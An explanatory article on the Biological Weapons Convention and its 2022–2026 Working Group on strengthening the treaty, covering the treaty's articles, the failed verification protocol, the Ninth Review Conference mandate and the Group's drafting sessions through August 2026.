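# The Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group on Strengthening the Convention, 2022–2026

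## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require, and what does it lack?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty in which states renounce biological weapons, which spread disease, and toxin weapons, which use poisons of biological origin. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* page lists 189 States Parties, which the Convention legally binds, and four states that have signed but not ratified it. Since 2023, a Working Group open to all States Parties has been negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention. Its last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

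In a video message to that session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). These gaps are long-standing. The treaty has only 15 articles, and its drafters created no organization to carry them out.

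### What the articles require

Under Article I, States Parties promise never to develop or make biological weapons, and never to acquire or keep them, whatever the circumstances. Article II requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited. But the UN office describes the Convention as "effectively" prohibiting use as well, presumably because a state must have a weapon to use it.

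Article III bars each State Party from transferring biological weapons to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each state to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Each state chooses its own measures, which in practice are things such as criminal law and laboratory regulation.

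Articles V and VI set out what states can do when they suspect a breach. Article V commits States Parties to consult one another, in pairs or as a group, and to cooperate in solving any problem that arises. Article VI allows a state to ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and all States Parties have promised to cooperate if it does. The weakness is that any of five countries can veto an investigation, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, which are also the Convention's depositaries (the governments that keep its ratification papers).

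Russia tried both routes in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. CBW Events reported that year that the Article V consultations ended without consensus. The Security Council rejected Russia's draft resolution. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) counts the episode among the events that led States Parties to discuss verification again. Few governments believed the charges, but neither procedure produced an independent finding that could have settled them.

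Article VII also commits States Parties to assist any member that a violation of the Convention has exposed to danger. Article X commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives each of them the right to take part. Article X is in some tension with Article III because a fermenter that makes vaccine could also grow a pathogen. Exporting countries want to keep sovereign control over what they sell, while importing countries want exporters to stop refusing sales. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) ranks the question among the most difficult the Convention's members have faced.

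Article XII, finally, provides for a conference in Geneva to review how the Convention is operating.

### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Convention prohibits holding any biological agent or toxin except for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purposes, and in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the Convention relies on it instead of a list of banned agents.

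Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject minute doses of it to treat muscle spasms. The Convention allows a company to make enough to supply clinics, but a state that holds kilograms of the toxin, with no medical or protective programme that could explain the amount, is in breach of Article I even if it has never built a bomb or sprayer to deliver it.

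Diplomats rarely mention the criterion by name. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the Convention's meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that because the criterion bases the ban on purpose, the ban also covers undiscovered pathogens and toxins, and no advance in science can make it obsolete.

The same feature makes the Convention hard to police, because counting vials does not show what they are for. Littlewood and Lentzos conclude that material accountancy, which tracks declared quantities and looks for discrepancies, will not work for biological weapons. That seems right, particularly as a culture can grow from almost nothing in days. Verification may still be possible, but inspectors would have to judge whether a laboratory's equipment, staff and output make sense for the work it claims to do, and governments can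 disagree about such a judgement much more easily than about a number.

### Meetings, secretariat and the consensus rule

The Review Conference is the only part of the Convention's present machinery that comes from the treaty text. It meets roughly every five years and takes the main collective decisions. The first was in 1980, the Ninth was in 2022, and the Tenth is due no later than 2027. States Parties have used these conferences to record shared understandings of what the articles mean and to gradually add the rest of the machinery.

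The oldest addition is the confidence-building measures (CBMs), which the Second Review Conference introduced in 1986 and the Third expanded in 1991. These are annual declarations about laboratories, disease outbreaks and similar matters, meant to reassure other states. States are politically but not legally bound to submit them.

For its first three decades the Convention had no staff of its own. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small secretariat inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, opened in August 2007 with three professional officers, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). It helps States Parties communicate with one another and acts as the clearing house for the CBMs, but it has no power to investigate. States Parties renew its mandate at each Review Conference, and the current mandate ends in 2027.

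A three-day Meeting of States Parties (MSP) takes place each year between Review Conferences. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) makes it responsible for managing the programme of work between conferences, including finances, and for considering the ISU's annual report and progress in recruiting new members. States disagree about how much more it may decide. One precedent for a larger role is the 2017 MSP, which adopted a work programme for 2018 to 2020 after the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on one and passed the task on. Some delegations would now like the MSP to oversee new bodies under the Convention, while others want to keep its powers limited.

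The question is rather theoretical for now, because the MSP has barely functioned since 2022. Russia objects to the terms on which observers might take part, and as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explains, this has stopped each meeting from adopting its rules of procedure, without which it cannot discuss substance. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 119 delegations at the December 2025 meeting. They set the dates of the 2026 meetings but failed to agree on a programme of work or the rules of procedure, and finished on the first of the three scheduled days.

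One state could do this because the Convention's meetings work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no State Party objects. The Review Conference's rules do not strictly require consensus, though. *Return to Geneva* (Sims, 2002) describes the procedure in Rule 28. Delegates must first make every effort to reach consensus. If a substantive matter still comes up for a vote, the President postpones the vote for 48 hours and keeps seeking agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the participating states.

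States Parties have never used this rule for a decision of substance. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) gives the usual reason, that most governments are wary of voting because they might be in the minority next time. The Working Group does not have the same option, because its mandate commits it to working by consensus.

Deciding by consensus has an advantage, because a state is more likely to carry out a decision it has accepted. Consensus is achievable so long as every delegation thinks the good in a text outweighs the bad, but it makes the outcome depend on the least willing participant. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference spent much of its three weeks reviewing the Convention article by article, could not agree on a final declaration, and adopted only a list of decisions about future work.

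### The comparison with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has most of what the BWC lacks. Its members declare their relevant plants and stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection on the other's territory. The full membership meets in regular session every year under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013). Members also vote; Sims noted in April 2002 that the United States had just brought a dispute over the OPCW's Director-General to a vote in its Executive Council.

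The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention is a little unfair, because chemical weapons are easier to inspect for. A military stockpile of nerve agent weighs tonnes and requires industrial facilities, while a biological weapons programme can be small and look much like ordinary medical research. Still, the chemical treaty shows that states will accept intrusive inspection of a large civilian industry if they want the treaty enough.

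It is debatable how much harm the lack of verification has done. Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators feared they would, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. But the Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries, ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after the Convention took effect, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The ban has probably discouraged most states from pursuing biological weapons, but it gave member states no means of catching one that was determined to cheat.

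### The protocol that failed

States Parties tried to fill the gap. In 1991, the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine whether verification was technically possible. Their 1993 report was encouraging enough for a majority of States Parties to request a Special Conference, a meeting called between Review Conferences to decide a particular matter. The Special Conference took place in 1994, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Building Stakeholdership in Support of Malawi's Ratification of the BWC* (2008). It created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The Group spent the rest of the decade negotiating a protocol along the lines of the chemical treaty, with declarations, inspections, investigations and an organization to run them.

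In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Group was then in its 24th session, which ended on 17 August without agreement even on a procedural report. The Fifth Review Conference met that November and came close to adopting a declaration; by one count, delegates had agreed on 95 per cent of the text. In the last hours of the final day, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The Conference then suspended itself for eleven months, which Pearson and Sims (2002) blame on the US proposal.

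One government's refusal ended the talks because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Guthrie argues that without this rule the group could have carried on, as a number of delegations wanted at the time. He is surely right about the procedure, but it is harder to say how much a protocol would have been worth without the United States, which had the largest biodefence programme.

The same consensus rule kept verification off the agenda for the next 21 years. From 2003 the States Parties held yearly meetings on set topics, which they had to choose by consensus. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which publishes Guthrie's reports, recalled in 2023 that there was "resistance in some quarters" to any discussion of verification, and this was enough to prevent its selection as a topic. The closest topic was "institutional strengthening" in the 2018–2020 programme, which let delegates discuss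 the subject indirectly. Meanwhile, positions hardened. China, Iran and Russia continued to argue for a negotiated, legally binding agreement of the traditional kind, and a few governments came to blame the Convention's weaknesses mainly, or even entirely, on the American decision of 2001. The United States and several of its allies opposed making a single binding instrument the only way forward.

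The Ninth Review Conference put "compliance and verification" back on the agenda in December 2022, as one of seven topics it gave to the new Working Group. The same decision states that the Working Group does not replace or change the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which therefore still formally exists, a quarter of a century after its last meeting.

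## What did the 2022 Review Conference ask the Working Group to do?

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022 largely because the United States had stopped opposing it. In late 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, proposed a working group on further measures for the Convention, including some that could "enhance assurance of compliance". Canada and the Netherlands then drafted text for a temporary group of experts, which more than two dozen governments co-sponsored. Several Western states that had kept quiet while the United States was hostile now openly called for compliance measures, as Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). Cuba went further and, in a working paper listed by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, proposed an ad hoc group to work towards a legally binding protocol.

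### How the Conference reached agreement

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, was due to supply the president but passed up its turn and kept the right to preside over the Tenth. The Western Group nominated Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, and States Parties moved the Conference from August to November to give him time to prepare.

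The atmosphere was poor after Russia's allegations that year about laboratories in Ukraine. One member of the Eastern European Group blocked Russia's candidates for Conference posts, so Russia left the group and declared itself a regional group of one. This had precedent outside the Convention, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, but nobody had expected it.

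Even so, by the last week most delegations supported an ambitious package of decisions. Bencini's team circulated three drafts between 11 and 15 December, and the package shrank over that period.

| | 11 December | 13 December | 15 December | Adopted 16 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main body | Group of Experts | Group of Experts | Working Group | Working Group |
| Meeting days a year | 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
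| Cooperation under Article X | Steering group and trust fund | Steering group and trust fund | Advisory group and trust fund | A mechanism, still to be developed |
| Science advice | Advisory process | Advisory board | Open advisory group and smaller reporting committee | A mechanism, still to be developed |
| New posts in the ISU | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Iran rejected most of the package on 14 December. It had done much the same in 2016, when it argued that a substantial work programme would make governments too comfortable without a binding treaty. This time its delegation told Guthrie that the reason was sanctions that states impose without UN authority, which negotiators call "unilateral coercive measures". Bencini would not name the countries that later kept the two new bodies out of the final text. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, report that Iran had long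 opposed a scientific body, although states from every regional group supported one.

The dispute over Ukraine blocked a different part of the document, the final declaration. On the last day, Bencini asked whether delegations could accept the text. After many minutes of near silence, Russia replied that it could not, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). In Arms Control Today's *Assessing the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2023), Bencini attributes the failure to language that Russia had proposed and the United States could not accept. The two accounts are consistent if Russia rejected the text because it lacked Russia's passage on laboratories, which the United States would not accept.

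The draft also lost a database for assistance under Article VII, an endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines (a Chinese-initiated code of conduct for scientists) and any mention of COVID-19. At 18:14 on 16 December, delegates adopted what remained and applauded. In the closing statements, Russia accused an unnamed country of blocking both the declaration and a verification protocol. The US representative replied by attacking President Putin's government, and his delegation walked out.

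Guthrie calls the outcome a mixture of "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral". The conference still agreed on a final document. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2023 both failed to do so.

Governments that disagreed about verification probably accepted a working group because it committed them to so little. Supporters of a binding treaty got verification back on the formal agenda, while the United States got a discussion that did not begin from the protocol it had rejected. The Group would need consensus for its report, so any of them could still block a result they disliked. Bencini conceded that States Parties had basically agreed on what to discuss for the next five years, and said that this was "as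 far as we could go".

### The mandate

The mandate is in Part II of the Conference's final document. In paragraph 8 the Conference asks the Group to work out "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to recommend ways of making the Convention stronger and giving it firmer institutions. The seven topics are:

- peaceful cooperation between states, and the help they give one another, under Article X;
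- advances in science and technology that affect the Convention;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation, meaning the laws and controls that each state adopts at home;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
- organizational, institutional and financial arrangements.

Bencini's team added the last of these only on 15 December. It is important despite its position in the list, because a cooperation fund or an inspection system would need someone to run it and pay for it. Under the same paragraph, the measures should support cooperation, research and economic development while "avoiding any negative impacts". Taken literally, this condition would be impossible to meet, since almost any inspection or export control burdens someone. In practice, it gives a delegation grounds to object to a measure that would burden its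 industry or restrict its access to technology.

The phrase "including possible legally-binding measures" is the central compromise of the text, since it allows the Group to recommend a new treaty without requiring it to. It does not specify whether a binding instrument would cover all seven topics or only some, or whether the Group should draft it or leave that to a later negotiation.

The 2022 mandate opens with nearly the same words as the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate about strengthening the Convention's effectiveness and improving its implementation. In the 1994 text, which the Russian Federation (2014) reproduced in a questionnaire for other governments, States Parties also recognized that "effective verification could reinforce the convention". The 2022 mandate includes verification as one of seven topics but does not commit governments to the view that it would help.

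Paragraph 9, which preserves the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, made the compromise easier for those who still wanted to resume the old negotiations, because they could join the new Group without conceding that the earlier one was finished. However, Arms Control Law's *Days of Future Past* (2014) argues that the 1994 mandate was less clearly a mandate to negotiate than Russia suggested, because States Parties did not encourage the Ad Hoc Group to move to a negotiating format until the Fourth Review Conference, two years later.

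Bencini thought that resuming the protocol talks where they had stopped would not work, and that verification needed a fresh approach based on current science. Guthrie doubts that negotiators would repeat the compromises in the two draft protocols of 2001, but he sees lasting value in some of the background papers, such as South Africa's paper on how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

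The remaining paragraphs set out how the Group is to work. Paragraph 11 applies the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the Group and commits it to consensus. Objections from a few states had just blocked most of the Conference's package, and this commitment gave those states the same power over the Group. Within weeks, Guthrie asked in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) whether the Group would simply run into the difficulties that the Conference had deferred.

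In paragraph 12 the Conference gave the Group 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, 60 in all, and urged it to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". That year was the centenary of the Geneva Protocol and the fiftieth anniversary of the Convention's entry into force. The cost was modest. The ISU estimated that a state then paying $7,000 a year would pay about $8,000 the following year.

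Paragraph 16 requires the Group to adopt a report by consensus when it completes its work. The report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if States Parties request one, "to decide on any further action". The Group therefore cannot bring any measure into force itself, even if all its members agree on it.

### The two mechanisms

Besides the seven topics, the Conference gave the Group a narrower task in two further decisions. In paragraph 18 it "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support cooperation and assistance under Article X. In paragraph 19 it uses the same wording for a mechanism to review scientific and technological developments and advise States Parties on them. In both cases it asks the Group to make "appropriate recommendations" so that the mechanism can be established.

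The Group could in principle study verification or national laws and conclude that no new measure was worth having. It could not easily reject the two mechanisms, because States Parties had already decided that they wanted them and had left only the design to the Group. But the wording did not establish either mechanism. Mackby and Katakam point out that under the draft of 15 December both bodies could have begun substantive work at once, without waiting for recommendations.

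The Conference specified that the cooperation mechanism is to be "open to all States Parties", but did not specify who may sit on the scientific one. The draft of 15 December had combined an open group with a committee of limited size for the scientific mechanism. Those details were removed, which left the Working Group to decide who may sit on it.

The timing is also unclear. Paragraph 16 provides for a single report at the end of the Group's work, but neither paragraph 18 nor paragraph 19 delays the mechanisms until that report. A government that wanted the mechanisms soon could argue that the Group should send its recommendations on them early, while one that wanted verification settled at the same time could argue for sending all the recommendations together. During the Conference, the Philippines suggested that the Group treat the two mechanisms as a priority.

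### The first session, March 2023

Two days before the Group first met, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) published *What's Next?* (2023), which noted that States Parties had yet to work out how to schedule the topics or bring in outside experts.

Eighty-two delegations attended the session on 15 and 16 March 2023. They elected Flávio Damico of Brazil as Chair for 2023–2024, with Camille Petit of France and Irakli Jgenti of Georgia as Vice-Chairs. Russia asked for more time to consider the Georgian nomination, which was approved the next morning. Petit presided over most of the session because Damico was also chairing UN talks on autonomous weapons until May. CBW Events reported that by August 2026 new ambassadors from Brazil and France had replaced Damico and Petit, while Jgenti remained in office.

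Russia tried early on to model the Group on its predecessor, the Ad Hoc Group, by proposing an agenda based on the one that group had adopted in January 1995. The proposal included an item on adopting rules of procedure, which the Review Conference had already settled. Russia also submitted the session's only working paper, on the topics that the Group should consider. Most delegations preferred to keep the seven topics as they were, and the main item of the agreed agenda closely follows the wording of paragraph 8.

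The US ambassador, Kenneth Ward, wanted the Group to identify "building blocks" that a later formal negotiation could turn into an implementation agreement for the Convention. The United States would have avoided such language for most of the previous twenty years. Many delegates agreed with Ward in informal conversations, Guthrie reports in BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023), but others expected the Group to assemble a collection of measures for some new body to develop. The session did not decide between these two views.

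Delegates spent much of the second day on the timetable. Some asked whether compliance and verification should have more time than cooperation or science, which experts had discussed far more in recent years. Others objected to favouring any topic over others. Delegates also debated whether the Group had seven topics or nine, and agreed to give each mechanism its own time. The schedule annexed to the BWC Working Group's *Procedural report of the first session of the Working Group* (2023) divides the 60 days as follows:

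| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation and assistance, with its mechanism | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Science and technology, with its mechanism | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Compliance and verification | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Assistance under Article VII | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Confidence-building and transparency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| National implementation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
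| Organization, institutions and finance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All topics together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Final report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Cooperation, science and verification get exactly ten days each once the mechanisms are counted, which looks like the price of agreement.

The schedule also gave less weight to the Review Conference's wish for an early finish. The Group would prepare its report before the end of 2025 only if it decided to by consensus; otherwise, it would do so in the second session of 2026. A single delegation could therefore hold the Group to the later date. Guthrie was surprised that delegates had fixed a programme so far ahead, and warned that those who do not want progress often insist on keeping to an agreed schedule when most others want to change it.

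## How does the Working Group negotiate?

The Working Group debated its topics one at a time in 2023 and 2024. Since August 2025 it has worked on a single draft text, at first in general terms and then line by line. It meets two or three times a year in Geneva, for a week or two at a time, and delegations hold informal consultations in between.

| Session | Dates | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
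| First | 15–16 March 2023 | Officers, agenda and timetable |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | First debates on cooperation, science and national laws |
| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | First debates on transparency and verification |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | New Chair; first debate on assistance under Article VII |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Deal on the two mechanisms collapses |
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | First debate on the Chair's rolling text |
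| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | Line-by-line reading begins; about half the text agreed |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Three-quarters of the text agreed, formally or informally |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | More than nine-tenths agreed; hardest issues still open |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Last scheduled session; opened on 7 December |

### From topics to a text

In the first phase, governments submitted working papers and spoke in turn in plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations. According to BWPP's *Discussions on international cooperation and assistance measures* (2023), they finished the August 2023 debate on cooperation without drawing collective conclusions. Most delegates seem to have thought it was too early to do so. Waiting was reasonable for some topics, particularly verification, which had long been absent from the agenda.

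The Friends of the Chair, diplomats whom the Chair asks to consult on one topic and suggest text, did most of the work of turning these debates into proposals. Each topic had at least two, often one from a Western country and one from a developing country. Laurent Masmejean of Switzerland and Angel Horna of Peru, for example, handled confidence-building. They wrote a paper of early reflections, discussed it with delegations online in June 2024, and circulated a fuller version that November. The Chair's text of July 2025 included some of their ideas.

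The Friends could also influence what the Group negotiated. On verification, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands and Alonso Martínez of Mexico found that delegations agreed on the need for some kind of system but not on how it would work. The two Friends concluded that States Parties needed a further body, the proposed Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), to settle the details. Since then, most of the verification text has been about that body.

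The Group's Chair, Flávio Damico, left Geneva in 2024 to become Brazil's ambassador to Ecuador. On 19 August, the first day of the Fourth Session, delegates appointed another Brazilian, Frederico Meyer, to replace him. Meyer had served in Geneva during the last stages of the Ad Hoc Group. He treated the timetable as flexible, moving to the next topic as soon as delegates had nothing more to say, and he was impatient with prepared speeches. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes him as firm but hard to predict, which probably increased his influence.

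In May 2025 Meyer circulated an "elements paper" based on the first five sessions. On 28 July, after collecting comments, he sent States Parties a rolling text, which is a working draft that the Chair revises as the talks go on. Meyer called it a tool, not an outcome in itself. It covered the seven topics but left out the two mechanisms, which he was discussing separately after the failure of December 2024.

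In August 2025, delegates suggested many ways to make the rolling text clearer or shorter, but gave little indication of which suggestions had wide support. Some found the text too detailed, while others wanted more detail. One suggestion was to rewrite it in the form of a Review Conference decision, so that delegates would argue about what to do instead of only describing their positions. Meyer did something like this in October, when he circulated a draft final report. By 1 December he had cut the draft to 29 pages, with one annex on the seven topics and one on each mechanism.

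After the cuts, delegates who had lost text they cared about proposed it again from the floor. The cuts had, for instance, removed every paragraph on transparency from the section on confidence-building and transparency. Many of the Friends of the Chair exchanged glances when Meyer said he had consulted them about the cuts.

### The line-by-line reading and the missed target

The Seventh Session, in December 2025, was the Group's last chance to finish by the end of that year, as the Review Conference had wished. Meyer banned general statements and took delegates through the draft one paragraph at a time. If they could not agree on a paragraph quickly, he "parked" it and moved on.

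The Working Group had reached page 8 of the draft by Tuesday evening, and the first three pages were almost entirely factual. On Wednesday it got through about a page and a half. When the session closed on Friday, after two evening meetings, the group had just reached page 21, and the revised draft had grown to 33 pages.

Meyer tried several ways of speeding things up. He sent delegates who disagreed about a paragraph to write a new version together, which sometimes worked. From the Tuesday he also followed Canada's suggestion to reject any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council", he told delegates.

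The rule reduced the number of parked paragraphs, but it could produce odd results. Kazakhstan had added a phrase about an international agency for biological security. Germany proposed changing the phrase, nobody else spoke in support, and Meyer marked the paragraph as agreed. The next day Germany tried again with several supporters, including Kazakhstan, but Meyer refused because he did not want to reopen agreed text. Guthrie, in CBW Events, thought that giving way would have made finishing that week less likely. The rule is also limited because a delegation that loses an amendment can still refuse to adopt the report.

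Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or delay the negotiations, and noted that both would look the same to observers in the room. He was more critical of Iran, which repeatedly proposed amendments reflecting positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

The Group missed its target partly because of these two delegations and partly because of its timetable. Half of its 60 meeting days had passed before the Chair circulated a text on the seven topics, and delegates then had five days to agree on a complete report. Starting to draft a year earlier might have helped, but an early text on verification would probably have met considerable resistance from governments that had not yet worked out what they wanted.

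To keep up momentum, Meyer called the Eighth Session for February 2026, and States Parties took five days from the August session to hold it. When the December 2025 MSP closed early, he also held informal consultations using the room and interpreters the UN had already paid for.

### Colours and brackets

The draft that came out of the December 2025 session was the first to use colour. The code, which gained its second colour by February, is as follows:

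- **Green** marks text that delegations have agreed in plenary.
- **Yellow** marks text that they have agreed in informal consultations but not yet in plenary.
- **No colour** marks text that is still open. Delegates call it "white".

Square brackets within the white text mark proposals that some delegations do not accept. A paragraph can contain both agreed and bracketed text, so delegations may have agreed on all but two words of it.

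Even green text is only agreed ad referendum, which here means provisionally. Each government accepts a paragraph on the assumption that everyone will later accept the whole document, and may withdraw its acceptance if they do not. This routine diplomatic practice lets delegates move on from the easy paragraphs without losing bargaining power over the difficult ones.

Meyer and the ISU have also used the colours to measure progress:

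| Date | What the figure counts | Share of the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2025 | Green | About half |
| 9 February 2026 | Green and yellow | About 60% |
| 13 February 2026 | Green and yellow | 75% |
| 18 August 2026 | Green | 90.6% |
| 21 August 2026, late afternoon | Green | 93.1% |
| 21 August 2026, close | Green and yellow | 93.5% |

At the close of the August session, Meyer gave a still higher figure, 98.2 per cent, by including the bracketed text, according to the United Nations transcript. That figure is not very informative, because delegations have not agreed on the text in brackets.

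The other percentages reflect real work, but they make a deal look closer than it is. They measure the amount of text, and much of the text was never in dispute, such as the restated mandate, the meeting dates and the names of office-holders. The words "by consensus" take up almost no space, but they determine whether one state could block the bodies the report would create. Meyer said in February that what was left "may be the most difficult parts".

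A paragraph can also turn green while the decision in it remains open. In February delegates agreed on a paragraph about expanding the ISU but left the number of new staff blank. Deleting a disputed sentence also raises the percentage without resolving the disagreement. Even an almost finished text can still fail, as the Convention's declaration did in 2001.

### What happened in August 2026

Between February and August 2026 Meyer held six rounds of informal consultations, roughly one a month, open to all delegations. These had turned a lot of white text yellow. He expected to start the Ninth Session by quickly turning the yellow text green, which had gone fairly smoothly in February.

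He set strict rules for the reading. A delegation could speak for three minutes on a paragraph and for two more if someone proposed new wording, and he would take silence as agreement. He also set aside the two most contentious issues, decision-making by consensus and the role of the MSP, and said he would consult on them separately.

Iran objected to the first yellow paragraph. Its delegate said that Iran had no objection to the content, but that the paragraph should stay yellow for now because it depended on other parts of the text. The United States, France, Russia and the Netherlands then held back other yellow passages. Russia cited the United States' reasoning from earlier that morning when it held back a passage on the science mechanism. Meyer called this "quite an improvement on international politics", according to the machine-generated United Nations transcript.

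Meyer was angry for most of the morning. He said delegations had been present when the text was marked yellow, and asked why they sent people to informal meetings if they would not stand by the result. Most of the yellow paragraphs were marked green on the first reading, but the others took hours. A small-group meeting that afternoon was packed and achieved little. Meyer sent everyone home early, telling them to "think about if they want to be serious".

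His frustration is understandable, but some of the objections were reasonable. One yellow passage stated that the cooperation fund would receive voluntary contributions from States Parties. The next words, "and other donors", were in white because the United States would not accept them. The Netherlands wanted the European Union, which is not a State Party, to be able to contribute. Turning only the first half of the sentence green would seem to rule the EU out. Meyer kept answering that he was asking only about the yellow words, which was true but did not address the Dutch concern.

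Russia proposed leaving all the text yellow until the end and spending the time on the brackets. This would have been consistent with green text being provisional, but it would have removed the slight pressure on delegations not to reopen green text, since any that do so have to explain themselves in public.

On Tuesday Meyer set aside a third issue, sanctions, and asked India to consult on it. He also asked pairs and trios of delegations that disagreed on other points to find new wording. On Wednesday he went further and announced parallel small groups on seven clusters of issues, of which five were active that day. France had suggested grouping the issues in this way the day before. CBW Events lists the facilitators:

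- India and Norway on sanctions;
- Peru on confidence-building measures;
- the Netherlands on compliance and verification;
- Canada and South Africa on the cooperation fund;
- Pakistan on science and technology.

The groups met in private for most of the remaining three days. Their facilitators reported to short plenary meetings, where delegates could turn the new text green. The ISU issued revised drafts through the week and the last one, Rev.7, on 27 August.

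By Friday evening delegates had agreed on the rest of the confidence-building section, most of the list of subjects for future verification talks, and several paragraphs on the science mechanism. They had also agreed on most of a paragraph about restrictions on transfers. That had looked unlikely on Wednesday, when the facilitator on sanctions spoke of "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". The group on the cooperation fund reached no consensus. The green share rose by only 2.5 percentage points from Tuesday to Friday, but this understates the week's progress because the newly agreed text was some of the hardest in the document.

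### The costs of working in small groups

The main argument for small groups is that they save time. Meyer assumed about 100 delegations in the room. If each used its three minutes on one paragraph, a single round would take five hours, but a plenary meeting lasts three. Small groups also let diplomats try out concessions they would not want to make on a public webcast.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing who is holding up a text or why. Until 2025, non-governmental observers could sit in on many of the informal meetings, and all of those at the Sixth Session up to 20 August were open to them. When Meyer wanted to webcast the extra consultations in December 2025, partly because Belgium's experts had already gone home, Russia blocked it, arguing that the meetings were informal.

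Several small delegations have only one person available most of the time, and that person cannot follow five groups at once. Some told Guthrie privately that they could not keep up. Sponsorship helps a little. Donors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August 2026, though BWPP's *Working Group discussions on confidence-building and transparency* (2023) reported nearly 60 in December 2023.

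Wealthier countries also had this difficulty. On the last afternoon, Australia asked for more time on Peru's text because it had not been able to attend every small-group discussion. Later in the meeting, it sent word that it could accept the paragraph. Spain had missed the discussion of a paragraph on the science mechanism and would not accept the new wording because it weakened a reference to gender balance. Under consensus, a delegation left out of a small group can still block the result in plenary, so some of the time saved in the small groups is lost.

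Delegations that took part in informal talks did not always support the resulting text. India presented a text on cooperation as a provisional understanding among delegations that included the United States, France, Germany, Cuba and Iran. The text said that a body "should" produce a report. Within minutes, the United States asked to change this to "may", and Iran asked for "will". Delegates in an informal meeting often lack the authority to commit their governments, or their instructions change. Meyer complained that the United States had supported other donors to the cooperation fund before opposing them.

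Turnover in diplomatic postings makes this worse. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several organizations put considerable effort into teaching diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events reported that perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part by February 2026, and that their absence was noticeable in the debate.

The method has worked best when delegates could settle linked paragraphs together. In February, Husham Ahmed of Pakistan led a small group on four paragraphs, from different sections of the draft, about databases and offers of assistance. He warned delegates that editing any one of them further could upset the balance between all four. Delegates spent four days on the paragraphs, made only minor changes at the end and adopted them as a package.

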